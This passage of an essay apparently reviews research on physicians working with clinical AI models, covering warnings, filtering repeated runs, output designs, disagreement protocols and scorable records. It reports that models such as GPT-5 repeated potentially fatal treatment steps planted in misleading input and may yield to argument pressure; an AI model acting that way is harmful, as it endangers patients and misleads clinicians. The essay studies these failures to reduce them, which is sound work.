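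The effect on harmful suggestions was uneven. Across the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For potentially fatal steps, it fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped consistently repeating any potentially fatal step, but GPT-5 improved little. Without a warning, GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs. With a warning, it repeated between 37.0% and 51.9%, depending on the strategy. That range is a difference of only about four steps, so the apparent increase may be chance, but there is no sign of a reliable reduction.

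The warnings also did little to help GPT-5 and Gemini rank the right diagnosis first after misleading input. The team didn't test the warnings in the later experiment, in which a clinician argued with the model. Warning a model to expect errors might help it resist bad arguments, or it might make the model dismiss good ones.

Someone has to decide when to use the warning. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the software should ask physicians to flag their uncertainty, which would give the model useful information if they answer honestly. But overconfident physicians, who need the warning most, are the least likely to flag uncertainty. Attaching the warning to every message avoids that problem but treats a cardiologist's careful finding the same as a guess. A record of each physician's past accuracy would be a better basis for the decision than either approach.

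### Keeping only what recurs

Because models don't give the same answer every time, another remedy is for the software to run the case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. Lopez and colleagues found that this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32.1% to 5.3% on average across the 21 model variants, and to zero for ten of them.

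The 32.1% overstates the risk to a physician who asks only once. The filter works only on errors that the model makes occasionally. It will almost always remove a dangerous step that the model repeats in a quarter of its runs, but it will almost always keep one that the model repeats in three quarters of them. In the second case, a physician who would have had a 25% chance of escaping the bad advice by asking once now gets it nearly every time. The 20 runs are not independent opinions, because they all read the same mistaken note. After filtering, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still repeated 29.6% and 33.3% of the potentially fatal steps, respectively.

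The filter also removed 20.5% of an expert's helpful steps, and the models never repeated another 6.4%. Those losses matter less than they seem to, because the physician had already suggested the steps. Losing a good idea that only the model had would be more serious. Suppose a test for a rare disease appears in 4 of 20 runs and the physician hasn't thought of it. The filter would delete it, much as the panels of AI agents that Zhu and colleagues audited sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. Showing rare suggestions separately, with a note such as "4 of 20 runs", would keep them available, though it would also let some of the harmful ones back in.

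Lopez and colleagues also recommend matching the arrangement to the model. A model that rarely changes its answer is best used as a separate second opinion, since arguing with it achieves little.

### One combined output, or only what is missing

Physicians in the Danish experiment counted the dipstick result twice, even with a reminder on every screen that the AI had already used it. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest changing what physicians see, and they describe two opposite ways to do it.

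In one design, the AI combines the dipstick with the patient's history, and the physician sees a single result without its components. This prevents the physician from counting the dipstick twice, but also from noticing if a component is wrong. Most physicians in the experiment wanted to see the dipstick, and hiding it would conflict with efforts to make AI explainable.

Bundling also works only for evidence that can be kept from the physician. A laboratory can send a dipstick result straight to the software, but a physician who examines a patient's calf already knows what they felt. If the system's figure includes those findings, the physician may count them twice.

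The extreme version leaves the physician out. Huang and colleagues mention a 2019 British trial of a smartphone app that let patients get antibiotics based on their symptoms and a home dipstick test. Nobody evaluated the quality of the prescriptions or what happened to the patients, so the trial can't show whether this was safe.

The opposite design reports only the information the physician lacks. In the embolism case, the system would report that the records multiply the odds of a clot by 4. The physician applies this factor to their own odds of 1 to 8 and gets a probability of 33%, without needing to know the system's prior. The two opinions stay separate, and the physician can question either.

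This also has drawbacks. The system must leave out evidence that it could have used well, including combinations such as a swollen calf in a patient with heart failure. It also needs information about what the physician has already seen, because applying the factor of 4 counts the records twice if the physician read them before the consultation. Physicians still have to give the new information enough weight, which the Danish physicians did not do when the AI's result was separate from the dipstick.

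I think the second design is better when the physician has examined the patient, and bundling is better when the software receives all the evidence directly. Huang and colleagues stress that explanation and training are crucial in the second design.

### Training and protocols for physicians

General training on AI hasn't reliably solved the problem. The physicians who became less accurate when errors were planted in ChatGPT's output had all completed a 20-hour course. The Danish results suggest that something much narrower could help. Medical students learn the mnemonic SnNout: when a highly *sen*sitive test is *n*egative, it rules the disease *out*. A rule of this kind apparently helped the Danish physicians with the dipstick. A hospital could print one beside the AI's result, such as "negative divides the odds by three, positive doubles them", and test at little expense whether it helps.

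Huang and colleagues also consider adapting the tool to its users. A developer could choose a cutoff that makes the tool's sensitivity and specificity equal. If both were 70%, a positive result would multiply the odds by 2.3 and a negative one would divide them by 2.3, so physicians who treat the two as equally strong would be right. But the tool would then miss 30 of every 100 infections, compared with 20 at the original cutoff, which is a large increase for the sake of simpler arithmetic.

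More accuracy figures may not help physicians who reject a tool outright. Huang and colleagues suggest addressing these physicians' doubts about what data the tool uses and how it works.

Marwaha and colleagues call for new kinds of training and collaboration, and think that structured protocols for conflicting predictions may be a promising approach. The findings so far suggest what one might include:

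1. The physician and the system each record a probability without access to the other's.
2. The software shows both figures and the information behind each. The physician checks for simple errors, such as the wrong patient's scan.
3. Each side gives the strongest finding for its estimate and the strongest against it.
4. Each revises once, and the record states which finding or argument justified the change.
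5. If the two estimates still call for different actions, the physician orders another test or asks a colleague, as in Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement.

The limit is one revision because both sides have shared their main evidence by then, so further changes are more likely to come from pressure or from counting the same evidence twice. A new test result would justify another revision. The limit will occasionally end a useful conversation too early, since ideal reasoners can need several rounds.

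The workflow that Everett and colleagues tested resembles the middle of this protocol but lacks its protected start and its limit on revisions. The full protocol would take too long to use for every patient. It makes most sense when the two first estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold for treatment or testing.

### Matching the workflow to the errors

Not every task needs both parties. Whether a physician should lead, the system should lead, or both should contribute depends on how accurate each is and how often they make the same mistakes. The model of 100 patients shows why both facts matter. The physician is still right about 80 patients and the system about 90, but the number that both get wrong now varies:

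| Both wrong | Disagreements | System right | Physician right | Correct if every disagreement ends well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 26 | 18 | 8 | 98 |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

In the top row, the physician makes every mistake the system makes, and the system is right whenever they disagree. An AI-led workflow therefore gets 90 patients right, and second opinions can't improve on that. If the accuracies were swapped and the system made every mistake the physician makes, the physician should lead for the same reason.

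In the other rows, the disagreements include eight or ten patients whom only the physician gets right, so a workflow built around resolving disagreements could improve results. The improvement has to justify the effort of reviewing 26 or 30 cases, and it probably does when the error would be a missed cancer.

A hybrid workflow suits tasks where the physician and the AI are better at different kinds of case, and someone can tell in advance which kind a case is. Everett and colleagues describe a study of breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, in which Wilder and colleagues trained a model to be strongest where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to ask for or defer to a human opinion. Another version lets the AI decide the cases on which its predictions are accurate and sends the rest to a physician. Huang and colleagues suggest that the physician should not see the AI's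 predictions for those remaining cases, because Agarwal and colleagues found that predictions in the middle range can increase errors.

If each case goes to either the physician or the AI system, neither can mislead or correct the other. The hospital also stops learning how much their errors overlap. It would have to keep sending some cases to both to notice when a new version of the system or a new group of patients has changed the balance between harmful influence and useful correction.

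These numbers are also hard to measure. If a hospital finds two shared errors among 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. The hospital needs many more cases, each with two independent estimates and a known outcome.

### A record that can be scored later

Most medical records would not supply those cases. A note that says "AI output reviewed, clinical judgement applied" doesn't show who thought what, or when. For the embolism patient, a useful record might look like this:

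| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the patient have a pulmonary embolism now? |
| First estimates | Physician 11%, system 50%, neither having seen the other |
| Evidence | Physician: examination. System: records up to 9 p.m. Both: the 20% prior |
| System | Version, settings and exact input |
| Revised estimates | Both 33%, because the evidence was separate |
| Unresolved points | Whether the records already mention the calf |
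| Decision | D-dimer tonight, then a scan if needed |
| Outcome | Scan result, or any clot found in the next three months |

The record of a disagreement has to state the question specifically enough for the outcome to settle it. "Concern about embolism" is too vague to turn out true or false. The record should also include the system's version, because an update can make an old track record misleading, and any unresolved points, because these can be lost in a tidy summary. Zhu and colleagues argue that clinicians need to know whether anyone checked the evidence and dealt with the disagreement, and that dissenting views should stay visible.

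A single outcome is little evidence about either party, but a few hundred records can show whether revising helped. Suppose a third of the patients with this pair of first estimates turn out to have a clot. The average squared error is then 0.27 for the physician's 11%, 0.25 for the system's 50%, and 0.22 for the combined 33%, so both parties improved by revising. A physician who had adopted the system's 50% would have improved less than half as much. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of both first estimates.

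Software can fill in most of the entries, so the physician only has to supply a probability and a reason. Even that is too much work to do for every patient, so a hospital could require it for disagreements that affect care and for a random sample of the other cases, including agreements. The hospital also has to follow up patients who never had a scan, because otherwise it will score only the disagreements in which someone was worried enough to order one.

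Physicians will also need some assurance about how the hospital will use the scores. If they face a disciplinary meeting every time they overrule a warning that turns out to be right, they will soon learn to look at the system's figure before writing down their own.
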